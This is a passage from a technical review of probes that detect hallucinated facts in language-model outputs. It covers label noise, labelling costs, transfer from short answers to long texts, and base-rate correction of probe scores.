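Suppose the annotator marks 1,000 entities, of which 200 are false, and errs at the rates found in the planted-error audit. It labels all 200 false entities as hallucinated, because in the audit it never accepted a planted error that it had marked. It also flags 15.8% of the 800 true entities, or about 126. In total, it labels 326 entities (33%) as hallucinated, and only 61% of those are false.

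A probe that is perfectly calibrated to these labels has an average score of 0.33, although only 20% of the entities are false. In general, if the annotator flags true entities at rate f, a true error rate of t produces a labelled rate of

s = t + f(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (s − f)/(1 − f).

If the annotator is equally likely to flag any true entity, the same formula converts individual scores into probabilities that an entity is false. With f = 0.158, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an 88% chance of falsehood, a score of 0.5 to 41% and a score of 0.3 to 17%. An entity that is certainly true would score 0.158. Scores overstate the chance of falsehood most at the low end of the scale, where most entities in a reasonably accurate text should fall.

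Wrong labels also limit the AUC that a probe can reach. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random entity labelled hallucinated above a random one labelled correct. A perfect probe would score every false entity above every true one. In 61% of pairs, the entity labelled hallucinated is really false, so the perfect probe scores it higher. In the other 39%, both entities are true, and if the wrong hallucination labels are random, the probe scores the one labelled hallucinated higher only half the time. Its AUC would therefore be 0.61 + 0.39/2, or about 0.81.

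| Entities really false | Entities labelled hallucinated | Share of those really false | AUC of a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 41% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 33% | 61% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 41% | 73% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 58% | 86% | 0.93 |

These calculated figures seem hard to reconcile with the measured ones. On LongFact++, Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 for the linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.93 for the variant with adapters. If the annotator flagged 15.8% of true entities at random, a perfect probe could reach 0.93 only if about half of all entities were false, which seems high for a model of this size. If 29% were false, the rate Han and colleagues found in biographies by a 70-billion-parameter model, a perfect probe could reach at most 0.86.

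The annotator may make fewer false flags on ordinary responses than on the audit texts. Its false flags may also be far from random. If it tends to flag obscure true facts, and the probe has learned to give obscure facts high scores, these shared mistakes will raise the AUC. Part of a high AUC may therefore come from predicting the annotator's labels rather than the truth. The published figures can't separate the two explanations, but the rule about Insufficient Information makes the second one plausible.

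Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, derive a similar limit for a balanced dataset with random labelling mistakes in both directions. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the measured AUC is about ε(2A − 1) lower than the true AUC, A. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect detector has a measured AUC of 0.90, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 has a measured AUC of 0.74. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gap between good and mediocre detectors but don't change their ranking.

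Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of two programs. This happened in *AtomCite* (2026), which tests programs that check whether a cited page supports a claim. One program used plain text extracted from the page, and it wrongly flagged nearly half of the claims that the page did support. It still scored better against the automatic labels than a program that used the page image, because many of its false alarms coincided with mistakes in the labels. When two human annotators checked the disputed claims without knowing the automatic labels, the page-image program scored better.

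The benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes training labels with 15% simulated noise, either random flips or errors that imitate those of human annotators, whose mistakes depend on the example. It also includes labels from a strong language model that was given the relevant text and judged whether each response fitted it. On one dataset, those labels were right only 74.9% of the time, even though the model didn't need to search for evidence.

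### Checking claims instead of entities

Splitting a long text into claims and checking each one predates the probes that now rely on it. FActScore, from 2023, splits biographies into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, extends the idea to other subjects. It rewrites each claim to clarify vague references, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with web search. Obeso and colleagues chose to label entities rather than claims because their probe needs a label for every token, and a rewritten claim no longer lines up with the tokens of the original text.

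Han and colleagues don't have that problem, since their probe reads the rewritten claim. They take labels from the existing checkers and assume every label is right. By their measurements, labelling with LongFact's web-search method costs about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, a third of it for the language model and two thirds for search queries. At that price, their largest training set of 4,469 claims would have cost about $30 to label.

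The training labels come from web search, but the labels for the biographies in the main test come from Wikipedia. Some of the drop in AUC between held-out LongFact claims and biographies may therefore reflect the different evidence rather than the different subject. For example, a true claim that appears on a university website but not on Wikipedia could be labelled correct using web search and false using Wikipedia.

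In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five methods for training models to make fewer factual errors. They scored long responses with VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims. Using a different source of evidence or judging model changed the scores more than any of the five methods did. They didn't test probes, but probes learn from the same kind of labels.

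Extraction rules also affect the base rate. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims irrelevant to the prompt, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. The irrelevant claims were evidently true more often than the rest. A probe calibrated on a dataset that includes them will predict a lower error rate than one calibrated on a filtered dataset, even if both datasets come from the same responses. However, critics of SAFE argue that its relevance check also discards many verifiable claims.

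### Labels without a search engine

Shelmanov and colleagues avoid the cost of searching by having GPT-4o label claims from its training alone. GPT-4o splits each response into claims and writes out detailed reasoning about whether each one is true. In a second request, it reduces that reasoning to one word: supported, unsupported or unknown. This worked substantially better than asking for the one-word label directly. Labelling one model's responses to 3,300 biography prompts cost around $100, or about three cents per response. If those responses contain the 57,671 claims used to train the head, the price is under $2 per 1,000 claims, roughly a quarter of what Han and colleagues paid.

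"Unknown" has a different purpose here from "Insufficient Information". Shelmanov and colleagues reserve it for general statements whose truth isn't worth estimating, not for specific facts that are hard to confirm. GPT-4o must still label those facts, and without a search engine it can only compare them with what it learned in training. If it learned a common misconception, it will label the misconception as supported. A detector trained this way learns to predict GPT-4o's labels, which may differ from the truth. The test can't measure how the two differ because GPT-4o labelled the test claims too.

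The choice of subjects reduces this risk. Shelmanov and colleagues asked about fairly famous people and places, so that the 7-billion-parameter model being tested would get much right but still make some mistakes. GPT-4o, which judged the claims, is probably much more accurate than that model on such subjects. The method seems less reliable for obscure subjects, or when the tested model is as accurate as the judge.

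Planting errors would take even less work, because the researcher would know every label in advance. Shelmanov and colleagues decided against training on planted errors because they differ from the ones a model makes on its own, and a detector could learn to recognise the difference. CH-Wang and colleagues had already trained span probes on synthetic errors and got worse results than with manual annotation. The objection applies less to the audit by Obeso and colleagues, which used planted errors only to test the annotator.

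Cost becomes a serious obstacle when someone needs labels continuously. *Features as Rewards* used probe scores to train a model to correct its own hallucinations. The paper estimates that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,064 if Gemini with web search had supplied the scores, compared with about $3,818 using probes.

### Labels that people have checked

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with labels for 18,785 entities. The labels are based on FActScore's atomic facts, which were already marked true or false. For example, FActScore splits "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" into a true fact about the date and a false fact about the place. GPT-4o matched these facts to the words in the original sentence, labeling the date correct and "Ramos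 Mejia" hallucinated. The researchers then checked and corrected GPT-4o's output by hand, but mistakes in FActScore's original labels could survive.

HalluEntity uses "entity" much more broadly than Obeso and colleagues do. It divides the whole text into meaningful units, which average 1.63 words, and counts neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct. This produces about 120 entities per biography and a hallucination rate of 15%. The rate is 31% among proper nouns and 36% among numbers. The same biographies could therefore have a base rate of 15% or more than 30%, depending on which words the annotator counts. Any comparison of calibration across datasets has to account for this.

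Hallucination labels also become more common later in a sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. English sentences tend to begin with a subject already given in the prompt and end with new detail. A score that simply rose through each sentence would beat chance on this dataset without containing any information about truth. Such a baseline would be worth reporting alongside any probe tested on texts like these.

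HalluEntity is too small and narrow to replace automatic labels for training, since it contains only biographies written by ChatGPT, but it is more useful as a test. ChatGPT's hidden states aren't public, so testing a probe on HalluEntity requires running the biographies through an open model, as Yeh and colleagues did with 17 open models to compute uncertainty scores. The result shows how well the probe detects another model's errors.

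### Labels that a program can compute

Amit and colleagues label outputs without judges. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks for which a program can compute the one correct output in advance, such as multiplying matrices, translating DNA sequences, or listing every item in a passage that meets a condition. A program then compares the model's output with the correct one, unit by unit, and marks a unit, such as one number in a matrix, as correct only if it matches exactly. The six main tasks supply more than 50,000 units, and the researchers can generate new ones at any time, so models can't have memorised the answers.

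Even these labels depend on how units are matched. Amit and colleagues compare units by position, so if a model leaves out the second item in a list of ten, every later item sits one place too early and counts as wrong. When they tried an alignment method that allows for such gaps, measured accuracy went up, especially on logic problems. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake. The strict rule would make much less sense for a list of facts about a person, where order hardly matters.

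SALT's labels are not in doubt, so it can show how confidence scores behave over a long output. Amit and colleagues used it to test token probabilities and the confidence that models state in words, but not probes. The prompts also contain everything the model needs for the tasks, so a wrong matrix entry is a miscalculation rather than a failure to recall a fact, such as the year of Curie's chemistry prize. A probe that detects one kind of error may not detect the other.

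## Do probes trained on short answers work on long texts?

Probes trained on short answers find some of the errors in long texts, but fewer than probes trained on long texts do. One experiment tested this directly. Later studies also found that performance drops, but their results differ on how much.

### The direct test

Obeso and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, one using only TriviaQA answers and the other using only long responses to LongFact prompts. They varied the amount of training data, repeated each run with three random seeds, and tested the probes on both kinds of text.

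On LongFact, the probes trained on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than the probes trained on long texts. (The graph's caption gives the gap as less than 0.10.) Training on more short answers raised their AUC, but the gap remained at every training size. The gap was smaller when the probes were tested on short answers from TriviaQA, where the probes trained on long texts had an AUC less than 0.05 below that of the probes trained on short answers.

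A loss of 0.10 in AUC means that a probe catches far fewer hallucinations. The main linear probe for this model, trained on a mixture of long and short responses, has an AUC of 0.85 on LongFact and catches 59% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate. If the scores of hallucinated and correct entities follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe trained on short answers, with an AUC of 0.75, would catch only about 38% at the same false positive rate. The same calculation gives 58% for an AUC of 0.85, close to the measured figure.

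It would also do no better than perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. Perplexity has an AUC of 0.76 on LongFact and needs no training.

The difference between the two directions may be smaller than the drops in AUC make it seem. If probes trained on short answers have an AUC of 0.92 on TriviaQA, a loss of 0.05 raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8% to 13%, a factor of 1.6. On LongFact, a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 raises it from 15% to 25%, a factor of 1.7.

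This experiment covers one model and measures ranking, not calibration. Obeso and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data rather than the simplicity of linear probes, so they expect it to hold for probes with low-rank adapters too, but they didn't test this.

### How well the probes do with long texts in training

Obeso and colleagues got their main results from probes trained on about 25,000 mostly long responses from five models. They measured recall at a 10% false positive rate.

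| Test set | Method | Llama-3.1-8B: AUC | Recall | Llama-3.3-70B: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Perplexity | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| | Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| | Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | Perplexity | 0.65 | 20% | 0.64 | 24% |
| | Linear probe | 0.86 | 58% | 0.87 | 65% |
| | Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 68% | 0.91 | 71% |
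| TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.90 | 75% | 0.81 | 50% |
| | Linear probe | 0.92 | 76% | 0.95 | 86% |
| | Probe with adapters | 0.97 | 91% | 0.98 | 95% |

HealthBench consists of health questions from patients and professionals, and none of its prompts appeared in training. The probes did as well on it as on LongFact, while perplexity did much worse. Changing the subject did not noticeably hurt the probes when the texts stayed long, although they had already been trained on some medical topics from LongFact++.

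Probes don't seem to need large amounts of long-form data either. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three other models on just 2,000 long responses each, with no trivia, and the linear probes reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. The comparison with the direct test is loose because the models differ, but training on a few thousand long responses appears to improve a probe more than any amount of trivia did in that test.

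### What later studies found

The closest thing to a replication is *From Signals to Transfer*, by Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026). They trained linear probes on seven short-answer datasets, including trivia, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice tests, then applied the probes to atomic claims from long texts by Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The texts covered 500 people, places, books and other subjects, with roughly 500 to 1,000 labelled claims per subject area.

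Probes trained on short answers worked to some extent on long texts, but their performance was modest and varied by model and subject. On Qwen, the best of these probes were among the strongest methods. On Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training, such as token probabilities, often matched or beat them. Some probes performed close to chance on particular subjects. The Llama result fits the estimate above, in which a probe trained on trivia does about as well as perplexity.

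Srey and colleagues also compared these probes with ones trained on 256 claims from long biographies, and found that their performance on other subjects was broadly similar. This is an easier comparison than the direct test, because 256 claims is a small training set and the biography probes were also being tested on new subjects.

How well the probes transferred also depended on their input. Raw hidden states were among the best inputs when the training and test data matched, but they lost much of their lead on new datasets. Summaries of token probabilities, or of how spread out the hidden states are, transferred better. The probes that transferred best were therefore not ordinary hallucination probes as this report uses the term.

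Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained each probe on 1,800 examples and made the training data progressively less like the test data. The scores below are prediction-rejection ratios for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the answers with the worst probe scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

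| Training data | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (token probabilities only) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

Probes lost almost all of their predictive ability on longer answers when the training data differed from the test data. But this test was different from checking individual claims. The longer answers were news summaries and responses to biomedical questions, and each received a single score for the whole text. A summary can also be wrong because it misreports its source, which is a different error from recalling a fact incorrectly.

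Those scores also depend on how the answers were graded. They use AlignScore, a program that estimates how consistent a response is with a reference answer. When a language model graded the longer answers instead, the same probes scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on unfamiliar data, still poor but above chance. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings change length, subject and difficulty together, so the results can't show which of these causes the loss.

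One result also casts doubt on transfer from long texts to short answers, the easy direction. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* trained probes on labelled LongFact responses and tested them on TriviaQA. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.83 but a recall of only 17% at a 10% false positive rate. A small neural network had an AUC of 0.92 and a recall of 69% at the same rate. The TriviaQA answers came from a different model, which could explain a loss, but the HealthBench responses did too, and the linear probe had a recall of 74% on those.

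These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports an AUC of 0.31 for entropy on TriviaQA, which is far below chance. Obeso and colleagues measured 0.94 for the model that wrote those answers. An error in the labels or the scoring seems likely.

### Labels that depend only on the question

One likely cause of the gap is the TriviaQA filter, which keeps only questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. All answers to a given question therefore have the same label. A probe can fit the data by estimating whether the model can answer the question, without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

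This shortcut is less useful in a long text. All eight items in the Curie biography come from the same prompt, yet two are false and six are true. A probe that had learned only how hard a prompt is would have no basis for scoring "thorium" above "polonium". The shortcut might still help a little, because the hidden state just before a date can reflect whether the model has learned that date.

Much of a probe's ability to judge short answers can come from the question alone. In the TriviaQA results of Orgad and colleagues, probing at the end of the question gave about three quarters of the improvement over chance that probing at the exact answer did. Filtering out the inconsistent questions probably increases that share.

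*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) offers similar evidence from probes that use only the question. These probes performed nearly as well as methods that use the answer when answers were short and constrained, but fell behind on tasks with long contexts and several steps of reasoning. The paper also found that, on open-ended tasks, training on the share of wrong answers to each question worked better than training on a yes-or-no label. The borderline questions that the TriviaQA filter removes may therefore be useful for training. But each question still gets only one label, so this method can't teach a probe to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

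Anyone with the probe scores could check this explanation by computing AUC only from pairs of entities in the same response, so that prompt difficulty is equal within each pair. If the gap between the two kinds of training grows, the probes trained on trivia were relying on prompt difficulty. The same calculation would show how much of the long-text probes' AUC comes from telling hard prompts from easy ones.

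### One marked answer, with nothing false around it

The TriviaQA labels mark only the answer, so training treats the rest of the response as background, including any other names or dates. In a long text, the probe has to give sensible scores to dozens of entities in different positions, many in the middle of a sentence.

A probe can fail just because it is applied at a different token position from the one it was trained on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA using hidden states from an extra token, added after the answer for a true-or-false judgement. It then applied them, without retraining, to the end of the answer itself. On Gemma-2-2b, a small neural network probe still worked well. On Llama-3.2-3b the probes performed close to chance, and on Qwen-2.5-3b none had a statistically significant result.

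The dataset was the same, so neither topic nor length can explain these failures. The change in position was more abrupt than in the experiment by Obeso and colleagues, whose probes used the answer's own tokens in both short answers and long texts. Still, position is a serious possible explanation, and its importance probably differs between models.

Short answers also never mix true and false entities. In a long text, an earlier error, such as the one about thorium in the Curie biography, could leave a trace of uncertainty that makes later mistakes easier to spot. That trace could also raise the scores of the true items that follow, which would make mistakes harder to spot. None of these studies isolates the effect, so there is little basis for guessing its size.

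### Topics and base rates

TriviaQA and LongFact cover different topics, but there is evidence that a change of topic alone has a limited effect on probes. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven datasets. Most failed outside their own task, and those for biology or arithmetic questions transferred especially poorly. But probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test recall of general facts, worked on one another's data. LongFact also relies largely on factual recall, so one might expect a TriviaQA probe to work on it if the form of the text made no difference.

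A difference in base rates can't lower AUC by itself. Suppose a quarter of the entities in a test are hallucinated instead of half. If the scores within each class have the same distribution as before, a hallucinated entity is just as likely to score higher than a correct one, so AUC stays the same, although calibration would get worse.

Differences in base rates between topics or tasks can still mislead a probe. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied documents or data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose, and in about half of its responses to the other two tasks. Flagging every response to the data task and no others gave an AUC of 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier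 reached 0.70, and the best method reached 0.75.

Those detectors could score well by recognising the task, which would not help on a new dataset. A logistic regression trained on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem. Its probe had an AUC of 0.89 on all RAGTruth tasks together, but averaged 0.86 when each task was scored separately.

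Balancing TriviaQA prevents this only for the dataset as a whole. If a model almost always fails on questions about minor television actors, a probe can still learn to give that topic high scores. In a long text about one such actor, the topic is the same for every entity, so it doesn't help separate the true ones from the false.

Other shortcuts come from how a benchmark presents its answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets and found that four place the answer text in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a baseline that compares only the wording of the answers had an AUC of 0.98. The paper's own probe reached 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. This flaw doesn't affect the TriviaQA data of Obeso and colleagues, because the model wrote those answers itself. But it makes other evidence of good transfer less convincing, such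 as the AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 that *Grounding Probes* reports on HaluEval questions.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained their probe on one dataset and tested it on another, and most of the AUCs were close to 0.5. These results deserve less weight than the finding about wording, because the same table gives an AUC of 0.64 instead of 0.96 for the probe trained and tested on HaluEval, and the difference has no obvious explanation.

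Probes also transfer poorly between tasks that don't involve trivia or factual recall. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang et al., 2024) trained probes for three tasks in which the model had to stay faithful to supplied information. The probes reliably detected hallucinations on the task they were trained for but generalised poorly to the others. Since they failed even without a move from trivia to long texts, the filter and the single marked answer can't fully explain why probes fail to transfer.

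### Does a general signal of truth exist?

Changing the short-answer data would help little if long texts and short answers had entirely separate signals of truth, and Azizian and colleagues argue for something close to this. They compared the weights of their probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes trained on all the tasks but one still did poorly on the task left out.

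Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They tested probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others, but failed (AUC of about 0.55) when a model gave a false answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data worked on everything, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind of statement didn't find it.

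The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their successful joint probe on examples from every kind of data in the test, while the mixtures that failed for Azizian and colleagues left out the target task. When Azizian and colleagues trained a joint probe on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse than probes trained for each task. A good general probe can therefore exist but be hard to find without examples from the target task. The performance gap between short answers and long texts thus doesn't prove that the two lack a common signal.

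Ordinary cosine similarity can also make two probes look more different than they are. It treats all the numbers in a hidden state alike, although hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. In the data of Ying and colleagues, there were fewer than 100 such directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore used a version that takes this variation into account:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

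Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' totals, w_A·h and w_B·h, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. So the similarity is the correlation between the totals the two probes give to the same test items.

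This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising given that the measure is a correlation. If one probe ranks the items in its own dataset well, another probe whose totals correlate highly with the first's will usually rank them well too. It would still be useful to compute the measure on LongFact for a probe trained on trivia and one trained on long texts, to see whether they give similar scores to most entities and disagree only about particular kinds.

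Stacey and colleagues provide evidence that long answers contain a usable signal, but that its relation to the hidden states changes between tasks. Linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on the same dataset, while a direction learned from a different task no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

It's less clear whether a more flexible probe would help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* found that a single linear direction misses part of the signal that transfers. Srey and colleagues found that neural networks generally transferred worse than linear probes, perhaps because they fit the peculiarities of their training data. Obeso and colleagues may be right that probe capacity isn't the main problem, but these results don't settle the question.

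### Differences in the experiment itself

Some of the gap may come from the labels on LongFact. Claude annotated both the long training texts and the LongFact test, so probes trained on long texts could score higher by copying its mistakes. Probes trained on TriviaQA learned from an answer key instead, so they could score lower on LongFact even if they were equally good at detecting false statements.

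Changing the training labels can greatly affect a probe's score. Stacey and colleagues trained a probe on longer answers graded by AlignScore, and it scored 0.39 on held-out answers from the same dataset. When they replaced only the training labels with a language model's grades, the probe scored −0.08 on the same test answers, still graded by AlignScore. The mismatch between an answer key's labels and Claude's is probably less severe, since both concern factual accuracy, but it could account for a meaningful part of a gap of 0.10.

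The late layer that Obeso and colleagues use by default may also have hurt the short-answer probes. When Stacey and colleagues tested layers on data like the training data, a middle layer and the last layer gave similar scores, 0.58 and 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, the middle layer scored 0.25 and the last layer −0.05. A trivia probe on a middle layer might therefore do noticeably better on long texts than one on a late layer.

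The number of labels is a weaker explanation for the gap. A short answer supplies one labelled entity and a long response can supply dozens, so probes trained on long texts get far more labels from the same number of responses. But Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples when the training and test data matched. The gap in the direct test also remained as the number of short answers grew.

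The loss of AUC seems most likely to come from labels that depend only on the question, the mismatch between annotators, and the use of a late layer. Position may also matter a lot for some models. A simple difference in topic seems less important, and a difference in the overall base rate can't explain the loss. This ranking is a guess to test, because the evidence comes from different models and tasks.

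### Changing one difference at a time

An experiment could start with Obeso and colleagues' TriviaQA training set and change one feature of it in each run. Every run would use the same model, number of labels and long test texts. People would check the test labels, so that no probe scored higher just for matching Claude's judgments.

| Change to the training set | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
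| Include a right and a wrong answer to each question | Labels depend only on the question |
| Write short questions about the facts in LongFact responses | Topics differ |
| Label every entity in each response, not only the answer | Training marks a single position |
| Ask eight questions at once, so that one response mixes right and wrong answers | True and false entities never appear together |
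| Have Claude label the answers using web search | The annotators differ |
| Make a quarter of the answers wrong instead of half | Base rates differ |

Some of these changes need a control. Asking eight questions at once also makes the response longer, so the control should compare mixed responses with responses whose eight answers are all right or all wrong. Questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time are borderline for it, so another run should use the same questions with only one answer each. Every run should include a middle layer as well as layer 30.

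For each run, the researchers would report AUC over all entities, AUC within single responses, recall at 10% false positives, and ECE. Changing the base rate should alter ECE but barely change AUC, which checks the set-up. If the original probe had learned mainly which questions are hard, pairing right and wrong answers should help most within single responses.

An easier experiment would be to train a probe on one randomly chosen labelled entity from each LongFact response, using the annotations that Obeso and colleagues have released. The topics, annotator and surrounding text would stay the same, but each response would have only one label, as in TriviaQA. If AUC hardly changed, neither the number of labels nor the chance to compare labelled entities within a response could explain much of the gap.

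The causes may also interact. For example, a probe might improve only with both paired answers and a middle layer, so each change would appear useless when tested alone. A final run should therefore combine all the changes. If that probe still stayed 0.10 behind on human-checked labels, the remaining cause would have to be something about long texts that short answers can't easily reproduce.

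## Can a score be read as a probability, or as the model's own belief?

If a probe trained on balanced trivia data gives a date a score of 0.70 in a text where only a fifth of the entities are false, the score can't be read as a 70% chance that the date is wrong. A simple formula can adjust for the lower share of false entities, but it relies on an assumption that probably doesn't hold in long texts. Treating the score as the model's own degree of doubt requires a different kind of evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated score may not match what the model believes.

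### Correcting for the base rate

The correction is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the chance that an item is false divided by the chance that it is true. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item with a given score is false are the product of two numbers:

odds given the score = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a score is how many times more often false items get that score than true ones do. In a balanced training set, the base-rate odds are 1, so a calibrated probe's score of 0.70 implies a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. In a text where 20% of entities are false, the base-rate odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying 2.33 by 0.25 gives odds of 0.58, which is a probability of 0.58/1.58, or about 0.37.

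For a probe trained at base rate π₀ and used at base rate π, the general rule is

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where p is the original score and p′ the corrected one. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives a version for any number of classes, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the rule for clinical prediction. The last two columns below use the shares of false claims that Han and colleagues found in biographies by Llama models with 70 billion and 3 billion parameters.

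| Score from a balanced probe | 10% false | 20% false | 29% false | 67% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

For a linear probe, the correction only changes the constant b. Correcting the base rate from 50% to 20% adds ln 0.25, or −1.39, to every total before σ turns it into a score. The items stay in the same order, so AUC doesn't change.

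Skipping the correction can cause large calibration errors. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.85, is calibrated on balanced data, and produces totals that follow two bell curves of equal width. At a base rate of 20%, its average score would be about 0.39. Every score would be too high, so ECE would equal the average score minus the base rate, or 0.19. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), even the best possible classifier for the original data became miscalibrated when the class shares changed. The correction restored its calibration almost completely.

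The user also needs the new base rate, which is hard to know before anyone has checked the text. Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it from unlabelled items. The user guesses a base rate, corrects every score with it, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that this works very well if the scores are calibrated on the original data, but modern neural networks' scores usually aren't.

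### Why long texts threaten the correction

The correction assumes that the share of false items can change, but that the distribution of scores among false items and among true items stays the same. Alexandari and colleagues call this label shift and give the example of a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

The TriviaQA filter removes borderline questions, so the correct answers in training are ones that the model recalls reliably. A correct date in a long biography, however, may be one that the model would get right only 60% of the time. Such a date will probably get a higher score than a typical correct trivia answer.

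The direct test by Obeso and colleagues is evidence against the assumption. Probes trained on trivia ranked entities in LongFact much worse than such probes rank trivia answers. A new base rate alone can't lower AUC, so the distribution of scores within the two classes must have changed.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a direction in the hidden states was fitted to prepared pairs of correct and hallucinated examples. The best AUC on those pairs was 0.943, but the same direction had an AUC of 0.477, about chance, on text the model generated itself. Correcting for the base rate cannot fix such a score, because it no longer distinguishes false items from true ones.

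The totals also need adjusting after a milder loss of accuracy. If AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.75 because the two bell curves move closer together around the same midpoint, each total should count for only 48% as much as before. The table compares the two adjustments at a base rate of 20%.

| Original score | Corrected for base rate only | Also corrected for the lower AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
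| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Correcting only for the base rate would make an item look very likely false when it is about as likely to be true as false. The midpoint could also move, for example if all entities in long texts scored somewhat higher than trivia answers. This would add an error that the table doesn't include.

Stacey and colleagues plotted Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA after reducing each hidden state to the two dimensions that best predicted answer quality in a training set. Better and worse answers partly separated when the training set came from TriviaQA, but largely overlapped when it came from a different task. The overlap is a reason to distrust the corrected probabilities, but it only shows that better answers are harder to rank above worse ones, not how far off the probabilities would be.

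### What the published calibration results measure

Han and colleagues describe their probes as well calibrated, but the figure they cite shows only how well the probes rank claims. They removed the claims that the probe scored as least likely to be true, then plotted the accuracy of the remaining claims against the share removed. For most models the curve rises, which means the probe ranks true claims above false ones more often than chance.

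Such a curve depends only on how the scores rank the claims, so, like AUC, it can't show whether the scores are poorly calibrated. The researchers could check this by computing the expected calibration error (ECE) from the scores and labels they already have.

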